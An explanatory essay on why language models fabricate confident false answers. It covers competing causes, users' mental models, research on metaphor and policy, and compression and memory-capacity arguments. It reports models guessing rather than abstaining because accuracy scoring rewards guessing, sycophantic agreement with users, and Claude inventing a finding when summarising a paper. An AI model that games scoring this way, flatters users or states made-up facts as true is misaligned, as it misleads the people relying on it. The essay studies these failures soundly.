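# Why language models make things up: how rival explanations shaped the remedies

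## What is a fabricated answer, and where could it come from?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Some of their answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one. Researchers mostly call such an answer a hallucination, a word borrowed from psychology. "Fabrication" is plainer, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred it.

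In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. The prompt requested a day and month only if the model knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

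Other models also fabricate answers about other obscure subjects. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were given 200 invented species names and told they could answer "NA" for any species they did not know. About a third of the 11,399 replies classified the species anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst, so whatever causes fabrication affects some models more than others.

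### Fabrications and their neighbours

A fabrication is a plausible falsehood that a model states in confident language. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied "I don't know", it would have abstained, which is the field's term for declining to answer. The reply "perhaps in June" would still have been wrong, but "perhaps" would have signaled uncertainty to the reader.

Kim and colleagues want researchers to separate confident errors from admitted uncertainty, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, and only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should make this distinction, but only four had done so in their own work.

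Some other errors look like fabrications but have different origins. A model may copy a mistake from its training text, such as a popular misconception. If the model had copied a wrong birthday for Kalai from a website, we would expect it to give the same date each time, but its three attempts gave three different dates.

A model may also contradict a document that the user has supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage, so researchers who study summaries would count it as a hallucination, while those who study factual questions might not. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that a detail the model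 adds to the source can also be accurate, even though many researchers would class it as an "extrinsic" hallucination.

Fabricated answers can also come from errors in reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained all the information needed to answer it. Part of the trouble is that models process text in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscount as a hallucination, but there is a good practical reason to treat it separately, since no extra fact or document would have fixed it.

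Liu and colleagues would use "hallucination" more narrowly, only for errors that come from a model's wrong internal picture of the world. They treat separately the cases in which training or prompting makes a model sound sure even though it may register its own uncertainty. Under their definition, nobody could say whether the birthday replies were hallucinations without first knowing the cause, which is in dispute. A definition based on visible features (false, plausible, confident) can be applied without knowing the cause.

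### How a model makes an answer

Surveys divide the process into different stages. Alansari and Luqman look for causes in six, from data collection to use. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use three (data, training and inference) and warn that a weakness from one stage can compound in another. For example, gaps in the training text may cause errors only when combined with an unstable method of choosing words. Four steps are enough for the birthday example.

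In **pretraining**, the model works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to give more probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The result is a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, points out that no statement in this text is labelled "true" or "false". A model picks up spelling and closing brackets because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. OpenAI compares this to training a program to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, which will fail however good the program is.

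Two explanations put the fault at this step. The first is that the fact is missing because Kalai's birthday appeared rarely or never in the training text. The second is that the model is a lossy compression of that text, as a small image file is of a photograph, and it has kept the general format of a birthday but lost the particular day.

The concept of calibration helps explain what a model should do when it lacks the date. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model toward at least a minimal form of calibration. If the model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. They cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice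 questions after pretraining and less so after later training.

A calibrated model with no information about Kalai's birthday gives each date a probability of roughly 1 in 365, which accurately reflects its uncertainty. But if the model names a date, that date will almost certainly be false, and the user sees only "15-06", not the low probability assigned to it. A calibrated model can therefore fabricate constantly unless something makes it abstain when the probability is low.

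**Post-training.** Developers next turn the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, human ratings and tasks with automatic scores. This is the natural stage to teach the model to say "I don't know", but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual incentives work against it. Most tests use accuracy scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know earns 1/365 of a point on average by guessing at random and nothing by abstaining, so developers who optimise for such tests end up with models that guess.

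OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove that scoring caused the difference. But it does show that ranking models by accuracy can hide a very large difference in how often they fabricate answers.

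In a related complaint, *A practical risk framework for large language model use* links the human ratings to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and avoid contradicting them. An assistant with that tendency might supply a date just because the user wanted one.

**The input.** A model's input consists of the question, any instructions and perhaps some documents. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the input. If these included a reliable biography of Kalai, the model would only have to read off the date. On this view, the fault lay in making the model answer from memory. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval substantially reduces hallucinations when a document contains the answer, but add that models still misread what they receive, or fail to resolve conflicts between a document and what they learned in training.

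The wording of a question can also cause a model to answer wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a prompt that asks for a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein and specifies a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein because the words "special relativity" are so strongly associated with him. They built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists and found error rates from 2.5% to 37% across eight model configurations. Many errors remained even when the model stated the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. A bare request for a birthday contains little misleading wording, though, so this explanation applies less well there.

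**Decoding.** The model outputs only probabilities. A separate procedure picks the words, often by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. Randomness explains why the three dates were different better than it explains why they were all wrong. If the procedure always took the likeliest date, the model might well have given 15 June three times, and the repeated error would have looked more like knowledge. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model has no stable answer. On this view, the random draws revealed that the model had no stable answer for the date.

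Some people think any system of this kind must fabricate, and they don't blame any of these steps. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never fabricate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else.

### What would show that something is a cause

All these explanations fit the birthday example at least loosely, so the fit is weak evidence for any one of them. A stronger test is to change one factor, hold the others constant, and see whether fabrications change. For the birthday, researchers could lower the temperature, add a biography to the input, retrain the same base model under a different scoring rule, or include the date in the training text once, ten times or a hundred times.

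The last of these is difficult with real people, since the fact may already be in the model's training data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) therefore uses invented people with made-up birth years and universities. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) do the same in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They wrote 50 mirrored pairs of fictional people and trained three existing models further, varying how often a shared fact appeared with one person and not the other. They scored how far each model's preference between the two people followed the more frequent pairing. From the lowest frequency to the highest, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3. Frequency therefore passes the test, though the size of its effect depends heavily on the model. However, the experiment measured a preference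 between two candidates, not how often a model invents an answer from nothing.

Kim and colleagues left the model and its information unchanged and varied only the phrasing of the question, the instructions and the decoding settings. Of the questions that two fairly small models first got wrong, the models answered 62% correctly under at least one variant and gave confident wrong answers to another 36% every time. Wholly absent facts cannot explain the errors on that 62%. However, the models answered the median question in this group correctly on only 13% to 17% of rephrasings, and some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

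They then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions with nothing but confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and nearly all of that drop was matched by a rise in admitted uncertainty. A single admission under any phrasing was enough to reclassify a question, so the figures overstate the instruction's effect. Still, these models could abstain on many questions where they had been fabricating. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar invitation in the birthday prompt but still named a date.

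A successful remedy does not establish the cause, either. Retrieving a biography would prevent the false birthday even if the main cause was training that discouraged the model from declining to answer.

### Arising, persisting and going unnoticed

The explanations conflict less once we separate why errors arise from why they persist. A missing fact or a misleading association can explain why a model first makes an error, but not why the error survives post-training, when developers are trying to remove it. The argument about scoring is meant to explain why it survives. Kalai and colleagues make the same distinction, with one analysis for pretraining and another for what follows. They need both to explain the wrong birthday, because the model had to lack the date and also be inclined to guess rather than say it didn't know.

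*H-Neurons* (2025) provides some independent support for an early origin. It reports that the activity of a small set of a model's internal units predicts hallucination. Detectors built on finished assistants also beat chance on the corresponding base models, in all six models tested. The predictive activity is therefore present before post-training, though it may not cause the hallucinations.

Current models also show that better factual recall doesn't guarantee more restraint in answering. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on a test of factual recall, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate.

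There is less evidence on why errors reach users *unnoticed*. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and being told that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poetry workshops in Manchester and Bristol, with no memory test and no such figure. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own. That is one anecdote, but software can miss such errors too. Kim and colleagues tested seven automatic detectors that look for signs of uncertainty. The detectors missed half of the confident errors that models still made when invited to say "I don't know".

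## How do people explain these errors, and does the explanation affect the remedy they choose?

Researchers can run experiments to distinguish the causes of fabrication, but most chatbot users have only the chatbot's answers and whatever they have heard about how it works. Their explanations still affect what they do about errors. Someone who blames the question will reword it, while someone who blames a gap in a database may just wait for a bigger one.

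### What users believe

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, used open questions to ask 63 final-year computer engineering students what hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them, and whether they knew why models hallucinate. Fifty-two offered a cause, though nine of them said they were unsure. Of the other eleven, five said they didn't know and six skipped the question. One author labelled each passage of the answers by topic, the other agreed with 93% of the labels on causes, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion.

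They interpreted the answers as reflecting four mental models, or simplified pictures of how a language model works. Some students imagined a **search engine** that looks for the answer in a store of facts and makes something up when it finds nothing. Others described a **pattern predictor** that picks likely next words and can therefore be fluent but wrong. A third picture was of a **machine without understanding** that can't tell true from false because it doesn't grasp what it is saying. A smaller group blamed a **vague or incomplete prompt**.

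In Shoufan and Esmaeil's study, students mostly blamed the way models generate text, and over 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned statistical prediction. Twenty comments blamed the training data, of which ten were about gaps in the data and only two mentioned bias. The study counted comments rather than students, so it doesn't show what share of the class gave each explanation.

Shoufan and Esmaeil worry most about the idea that a language model works like a search engine, because it encourages people to think that fabrications would disappear if the data were complete. The worry is fair, but these students weren't entirely wrong. Although a language model on its own doesn't look anything up, missing facts may still be part of the reason DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays. A student who thinks the model searched and found nothing is wrong about the mechanism but may still predict quite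 well which questions are likely to produce made-up answers.

The four models also leave out several students' observation that GPT doesn't say when it lacks an answer. One wrote, "I've never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer", and concluded that it answers for the sake of answering. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. Shoufan and Esmaeil grouped such comments with those about predicting words, under text generation. But the two explanations lead to different remedies, because developers can train a word predictor to decline to answer.

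These findings all come from one technical class at one university. The students answered online and could have looked up the causes or asked a chatbot, and one mentioned "doing some research" first. The public is probably less well informed than these students.

An earlier interview study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), included people with less training. The researchers talked to 19 ChatGPT users about privacy and explored how they thought ChatGPT produced a reply. Eight described a "super searcher" that looks for keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Four treated the process as more or less magic. Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a trained model generates the reply word by word.

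The same interviews contain some evidence that people's mental models affect the precautions they take, though the danger here was a privacy leak. Eight participants thought the system used their messages only to judge whether its replies had satisfied them. One of them could not see how a zip code typed into a prompt could affect a later reply to anyone. The interviewers then explained that models can memorise training text and repeat it to the 16 people who had not brought this up. Most remained unconcerned. Four were surprised and more worried, and three of those said they might change what they shared.

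Experience affects what people take an error to be. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and encounter nonsensical replies. Participants who had a computer science background or regularly used such models saw the replies as errors. Novices saw the model as acting on its own, and an assistant that had seemed polite could come to seem alien or even hostile. Nonsense differs from fabrication because it looks wrong at once. But the novices' reaction fits a concern about false answers generally, raised by the philosopher Šekrst (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, that people may mistake them for signs of a mind. People who see a malfunction will presumably want it repaired, while those who think the model has a will of its own may want it restrained.

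People also disagree about who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot replies. Participants variously blamed companies and developers, the model, and users. These examples were not fabrications, but people could blame the same parties when a model gives a false birthday.

Shoufan and Esmaeil collected 96 usable comments on how students identify hallucinations, and 46% described some kind of verification. Of these, 70% involved outside sources such as lecture slides, and 30% involved going back to the same model, for example by asking the question again. In the remaining comments, students relied on an answer seeming illogical, too general or otherwise odd, which is a poor way to catch errors that sound right. Shoufan and Esmaeil report explanations and checking habits separately, so their study doesn't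 show whether students who thought of the model as a pattern predictor checked more than those who thought of it as a search engine.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen a little and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group had apparently never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them one, so learning that these errors happen was enough to lower their trust, without any theory of why.

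*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor of a student returning the following week. Replies in which it stated a limitation and declined before trying were linked to at least as much loss of engagement as outright errors. These are correlations in a small group, and refusing a task is not quite the same as saying "I don't know". Still, they suggest that abstention could be unpopular with the people it is meant to protect, whatever they believe about the cause of the errors.

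### Names that carry a diagnosis

In AI, "hallucination" originally meant something desirable. Around 2000, computer vision researchers used it for techniques that add plausible pixels to a blurred or low-resolution image, according to Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) in *AI Hallucinations*. Later vision researchers used it for an error in which a program captions or detects an object that is not in the picture. By 2017, machine translation researchers were describing output that read fluently but had nothing to do with the original sentence, and summarization researchers used "hallucination" for content that did not match the source document.

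All those cases had an input to compare the output with. The metaphor of seeing something that isn't there fits a caption that mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, but it fits less well when somebody asks a chatbot for someone's birthday without giving it a picture or document to misread.

The word "hallucination" spread anyway. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of it outside computer science from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By October 2023 they had collected 333 definitions, from fields including medicine and law, with no agreement on what the word meant. Psychiatric researchers, whose views Maleki and colleagues summarise, objected that a model has no senses, so its errors come from data and prompts rather than from perception. They also objected that calling a software fault a hallucination adds to the stigma of schizophrenia.

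One popular replacement for "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false memories with no intention to deceive. It places the fault in memory rather than perception, which makes supplying the missing memory look like the natural remedy. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, prefer it as a general term, but they also match different errors to psychological phenomena, including suggestibility, source amnesia (forgetting where one learned something) and the recency effect (giving most weight to the latest information). They say a more exact name should lead to a more exact solution.

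Berberette and colleagues' own examples make that doubtful. They asked LLaMA-2, a small open model, to describe detritivores (animals that feed on dead matter) and cite a source. It cited a paper that does not exist. They call this source amnesia, which assumes that the model once had a source and lost track of it. But the model may never have linked the description to any paper, and may have produced a citation only because it was asked for one. Nobody had tested either explanation when they chose the name. If the model lost the source, the remedy is to record sources during training, but if it never had one, the remedy is to teach it to decline to give a citation.

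In another example, GPT-4 correctly identified 17077 as a prime number in March 2023 but got it wrong in June. Berberette and colleagues speculate, by analogy with the recency effect in human memory, that the model was favouring recent feedback from users. The change could have had many other causes, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company could check their explanation.

Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation" and "delusion" also borrow from mental illness, and they include "fabrication" among their preferred alternatives. But a fabricated alibi is a lie, so "fabrication" hints at an intention the model need not have. It may also make people look harder for someone to blame, since people are usually held responsible for fabrications but not for hallucinations. Other names, such as "stochastic parrot" and "blurry JPEG", imply a whole theory of how the technology works.

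### Can a metaphor change the remedy?

The idea that an explanation can affect the choice of remedy is older than chatbots. The planning theorist Donald Schön used the term "generative metaphor" for a description that carries a way of seeing from one subject to another and so sets the problem to be solved. The metaphor largely determines which policy people favour before they compare the alternatives. Officials who see a run-down neighbourhood as a disease, for example, will see clearing it as a cure, while those who see it as a community will see the same clearance as destruction.

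*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes a case in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police withheld information that could have protected some of them because they wanted to trap the attacker. In the view of a criminal justice scholar who analysed the case, the police saw themselves as hunters and forgot their duty to protect the community. No one can rerun the case with a different metaphor to test this explanation, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky turned to experiments.

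They first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a literal wild beast or a literal virus. Everyone wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it, and to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread. In the first experiment, 485 students read about crime in the invented city of Addison, described to half of them as a wild beast preying on the city and to the other half as a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same statistics, 46,177 crimes in 2004 and more than 55,000 in 2007. Readers of the beast version were more inclined to propose catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version were more inclined to propose treating root causes such as poverty and poor education.

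Four online experiments followed:

| Participants | What changed | Result |
|---:|---|---|
| 347 | Only one word differed: crime was a "beast" or a "virus" | Proposals still differed |
| 312 | Participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" first, then read a report without the metaphor | No difference |
| 185 | Participants chose an issue to investigate, such as schools or the police force | Choices matched the metaphor |
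| 190 | The metaphor came at the end of the report | No effect |

The two null results help to explain how the effect might work. Having the word "beast" in mind was not enough, and when the metaphor came after the facts, it was too late to affect how people organised them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that the metaphor could shift opinion by more than the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans. Yet when asked which part of the report had influenced them most, people pointed to the statistics.

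*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up, gave readers a fixed list of policies and again found that the metaphor affected their choices, even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. The study counted street patrols, longer sentences and neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement. Including the watch schemes is debatable, since that option also mentioned community outreach.

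Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, thought the design left room for other explanations. Nobody had compared the two metaphors with a neutral text, so there was no way to tell whether the beast metaphor had pushed people toward enforcement or the virus metaphor had pushed them away from it. The one-word version also contained other metaphors, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened" and the city having "succumbed" to crime, which readers could fit to either an animal attack or an infection.

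They therefore ran four experiments that added a version calling crime "a problem", and they tested texts with and without the supporting metaphors. In the first two, they also asked people's preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

The first three experiments found no effect, but the researchers calculated that these experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, compared with about 95% for a medium-sized one. They made the fourth experiment large enough to detect a small effect and still found none.

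Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded with two new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They report that public opinion on crime had shifted since the early studies, which made the older materials a less reliable test. With updated materials, the metaphors again influenced people's reasoning. This defence is reasonable, but an effect that depends on the wording of the options and the state of public opinion is fragile. It would be rash to assume that the word "hallucination" by itself has steered anyone toward a policy. A longer explanation that gives people a mechanism to reason from might influence them more than a single word.

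### Experiments on explanations of AI

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on fabrication, in which researchers would tell one group that models fabricate because they lack facts and another that training rewards guessing, then ask both to choose among remedies. Some of the experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) flag uncertain suggestions, describe where an AI tends to fail, or train people in prompting, then measure whether people catch errors or rely on the AI less. Such cues show people when to be suspicious but don't explain why the errors occur.

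The closest test concerns explanations of language models in general. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained that a model predicts the next most probable word. The others presented models as tools for everyday tasks or as companions. People who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident about using them.

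A second experiment measured the behavior of 604 new participants. Some watched the same videos and others watched none. They then answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half, including some of the correct ones, contradicted themselves. For example, one answer included the claims that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was completely banned.

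Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no reliable difference overall. But the video did matter when Theta contradicted itself. Participants then agreed with it 62% of the time overall, and only 57% of the time if they had seen the machine video.

This modestly supports Shoufan and Esmaeil's recommendation to teach people that models predict words. The machine video helped people act on a visible warning sign, but most fabrications contain no such sign. "15 June" doesn't contradict itself, and neither did the finding that Claude invented for Illingworth's paper. When Theta's answers were consistent, viewers of the machine video went along with them 87% of the time, no less often than participants as a whole. The stakes were low and the video didn't cover fabrication specifically, so a more specific explanation might work better.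 Chen and colleagues did not ask participants what developers or governments should do.

The case that ordinary users' explanations determine the remedies they choose is therefore weak. For developers and lawmakers, the evidence has to come from what they said and did. *New sources of inaccuracy* makes a useful distinction between the supply of false answers and the demand side, where an authoritative tone leads readers to accept them. Every row of this table except the last concerns supply. An explanation justifies a remedy only if it could fail a test, so the table also gives an observation that would count against each explanation.

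| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model searches a database and finds nothing | A fuller database or a better search | A model with no database attached answers many questions correctly |
| Training compresses the text and loses detail | Larger models, or access to the original text | With the same training text, larger models get rare details wrong just as often |
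| Decoding picks words at random | A lower temperature | The false answers remain when the model always takes the likeliest word |
| The model lacks the fact | More training data, or retrieval | The model fabricates an answer that it gives correctly when asked in other words |
| The prompt is vague or misleading | Lessons in prompting, or automatic rewording | Clear, complete questions produce as many fabrications as vague ones |
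| Post-training teaches the model to answer regardless | Training that rewards abstention when the model is unsure | The same base model fabricates just as often after such training |
| Accuracy scoring rewards guessing | Tests that penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention | Developers who optimise for the new tests still produce models that guess as much |
| Fabrication is built into the technology | Limits on use, human checking, or a different kind of system | A language model answers a useful range of questions and abstains on the rest |
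| Readers trust fluent, confident text | Warnings, displays of confidence, or lessons in checking | Readers accept false answers equally often whatever the tone |

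## Are fabrications a side effect of compressing the training text?

The best-known case for blaming compression is "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that *The New Yorker* published in February 2023. Its main example is a photocopier. In July 2013, a Xerox machine copied a construction plan and labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the much larger room beside it as 14. Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traces such errors to how the machines compressed images. They cut a page into small patches, grouped the ones that looked alike, and stored a single patch for each group. When a machine grouped a 6 with an 8, the copy could show a perfectly sharp 8 in both places.

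Chiang argues that ChatGPT treats the web in much the same way. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is "lossy" because it discards fine detail to keep files small. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a short post named after Chiang's essay, calls the analogy brilliant and describes ChatGPT as a highly lossy compression of a vast amount of information that fills the gaps with "grammatically correct interpolation". On this view, a fabrication is a compression artefact, like the wrong room size.

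The copier is a better analogy for fabrication than the JPEG. A heavily compressed photograph looks blurry, so the viewer can see that detail is missing, but a crisp "14" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Kriesel's group noticed the error only because a visibly larger room was labelled as the smaller one. One Xerox model made the same substitutions on every scan, while another produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

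The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow replied a week later in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), on the blog Computational Complexity. He argued that a JPEG is meant to recreate the original picture, but ChatGPT doesn't have to recreate the original text. Many possible Wikipedia articles on a topic would be as good as the existing one, and an ideal ChatGPT would pick one of them at random. Fortnow compared the process to making frozen orange juice. Training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes water from juice, and the model adds randomness back when it writes.

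Fortnow is right about wording, since many sentences can state a birthday, but only one date is correct. If training removes the date along with the rest of the water, the model will add back some other date in a well-formed sentence, and probably a different one each time. Fortnow meant to correct Chiang, yet his analogy explains the three birthdays better than Chiang's does, because a JPEG decodes to the same image every time.

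The software developer Domenic Denicola called the compression analogy "wrong and misleading" and proposed another, borrowed from the writer Janus. In this view, a language model is a simulator, and ChatGPT is one character it has learned to simulate, a bland and long-winded assistant. Unlike compression, this explains why, by Denicola's account, the default assistant may fail a simple word problem that the same model solves when asked to play an algebra teacher. It is less help in explaining made-up birthdays, because a model can play a biographer who knows the date but still has to get the date from somewhere.

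### Prediction as compression

Under the metaphor lies some exact mathematics. A method called arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a compressed file. It spends about −log₂ *p* bits on each piece of text to which the model gave probability *p*, so a piece with an even chance costs one bit and a piece with a one-in-eight chance costs three. For a whole text, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of the file as approximately

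Σ −log₂ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

where *xᵢ* is the piece at position *i* and the model sees everything before it. Pretraining pushes down this same quantity, so a model that learns to predict text better also learns to compress it better. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) took the equivalence literally and used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to compress other kinds of data. It shrank image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3%.

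This kind of compression is lossless, however. If a model gives every date the same chance of being Kalai's birthday, the compressed file uses log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to record which date appeared, and the decoder uses those bits to restore it. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats the model and the compressed data as two parts of one code. A chatbot user gets only the model, so when it reaches the date, decoding uses random bits in place of the missing ones. It is therefore fair to call a chatbot lossy, but the equivalence between prediction and lossless compression doesn't by itself show that any information has been lost.

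### How much fits

A model has to store any detail it keeps in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because they chose these details at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

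At that rate, a model with a billion parameters holds 2 billion bits. A day and month take 8.5 bits, so about 235 million birthdays would fit if the model stored nothing else, not even the names. The invented biographies give a more realistic figure. Each takes about 48 bits plus a few for the name, so roughly 40 million would fit.

The 2 bits are not a constant of nature. Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on data with no patterns to learn and put capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with another family of small models and got about 0.8. What else the model reads matters more. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact only 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When they also made seven-eighths of the training text junk, the capacity left for the useful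 facts fell another twentyfold. The same sum then gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Birthdays per billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Morris and colleagues' estimate | 3.6 | 423 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 235 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 117 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 92 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures among junk | 0.05 | 6 million |

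Even the last row has room for Kalai's birthday, and a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so a shortage of space can't be the whole reason DeepSeek-V3 lacked the date. But the facts used for this estimate each appeared at least 100 times in training, and a researcher's birthday may appear on the web once or never. The estimate also doesn't show which facts a model retains. Grammar and reasoning improve prediction on almost every sentence, while one person's birthday improves it on only a handful, so training does less to make the model store the birthday. The model also doesn't keep birthdays in separate records that someone could look up or delete, which is one reason lawyers disagree about whether it "stores" personal data at all.

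### What limited memory forces

Several theorists have tried to show that fabrication follows from finite memory. The simplest argument, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025), is that a long enough list of questions has more possible sets of answers than there are models of any fixed size, so a given model must be unable to produce some of those sets. This is true, but it applies equally to an encyclopedia and gives no error rate.

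Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, do give one. They imagine *N* questions, each with *K* equally likely answers and no pattern connecting them. A model sees the answers to *M* of the questions, has *B* bits in which to store them, and must then answer a question drawn from all *N* without looking anything up. Its error rate is at least

(*M*/*N*) · δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*K*)

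The first part is the loss on facts the model saw, where δ is the lowest error rate any code can achieve with *B*/*M* bits per fact. The second part is guessing about facts it never saw. For birthdays, *K* is 365. If the model has 8.5 bits for each birthday it saw, δ is zero. With half as many bits, even the best possible code has an error rate of about 39% on those birthdays. If the model also saw only half of all the birthdays, its overall error rate can't go below about 69%.

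Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an existing model, on random pairs of names and numbers, using a small set of added parameters. As they added pairs, the model made more errors on pairs it had been trained on, and a larger set of added parameters delayed the rise. This is good evidence that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to recall it because it lacks capacity. Wang and colleagues don't present limited capacity as a complete theory of hallucination. More training data need not make recall worse overall, because a model could retain some facts intact without storing the rest.

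The bound also assumes that the model has to answer. It counts errors but doesn't explain why a model that has lost a date gives one anyway, when a lossy memory could just as well return "some time in the autumn" or nothing.

### Why the errors sound sure

Fabrications may partly be a side effect of compression, because the form of a sentence takes much less information to store than its facts. In the theoretical model of *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, training picks up syntax first and then facts in order of frequency. A language model would learn how biographies state a birthday long before it had learned most of the birthdays. Since few biographies leave the date blank, it might fill in a date it hasn't learned.

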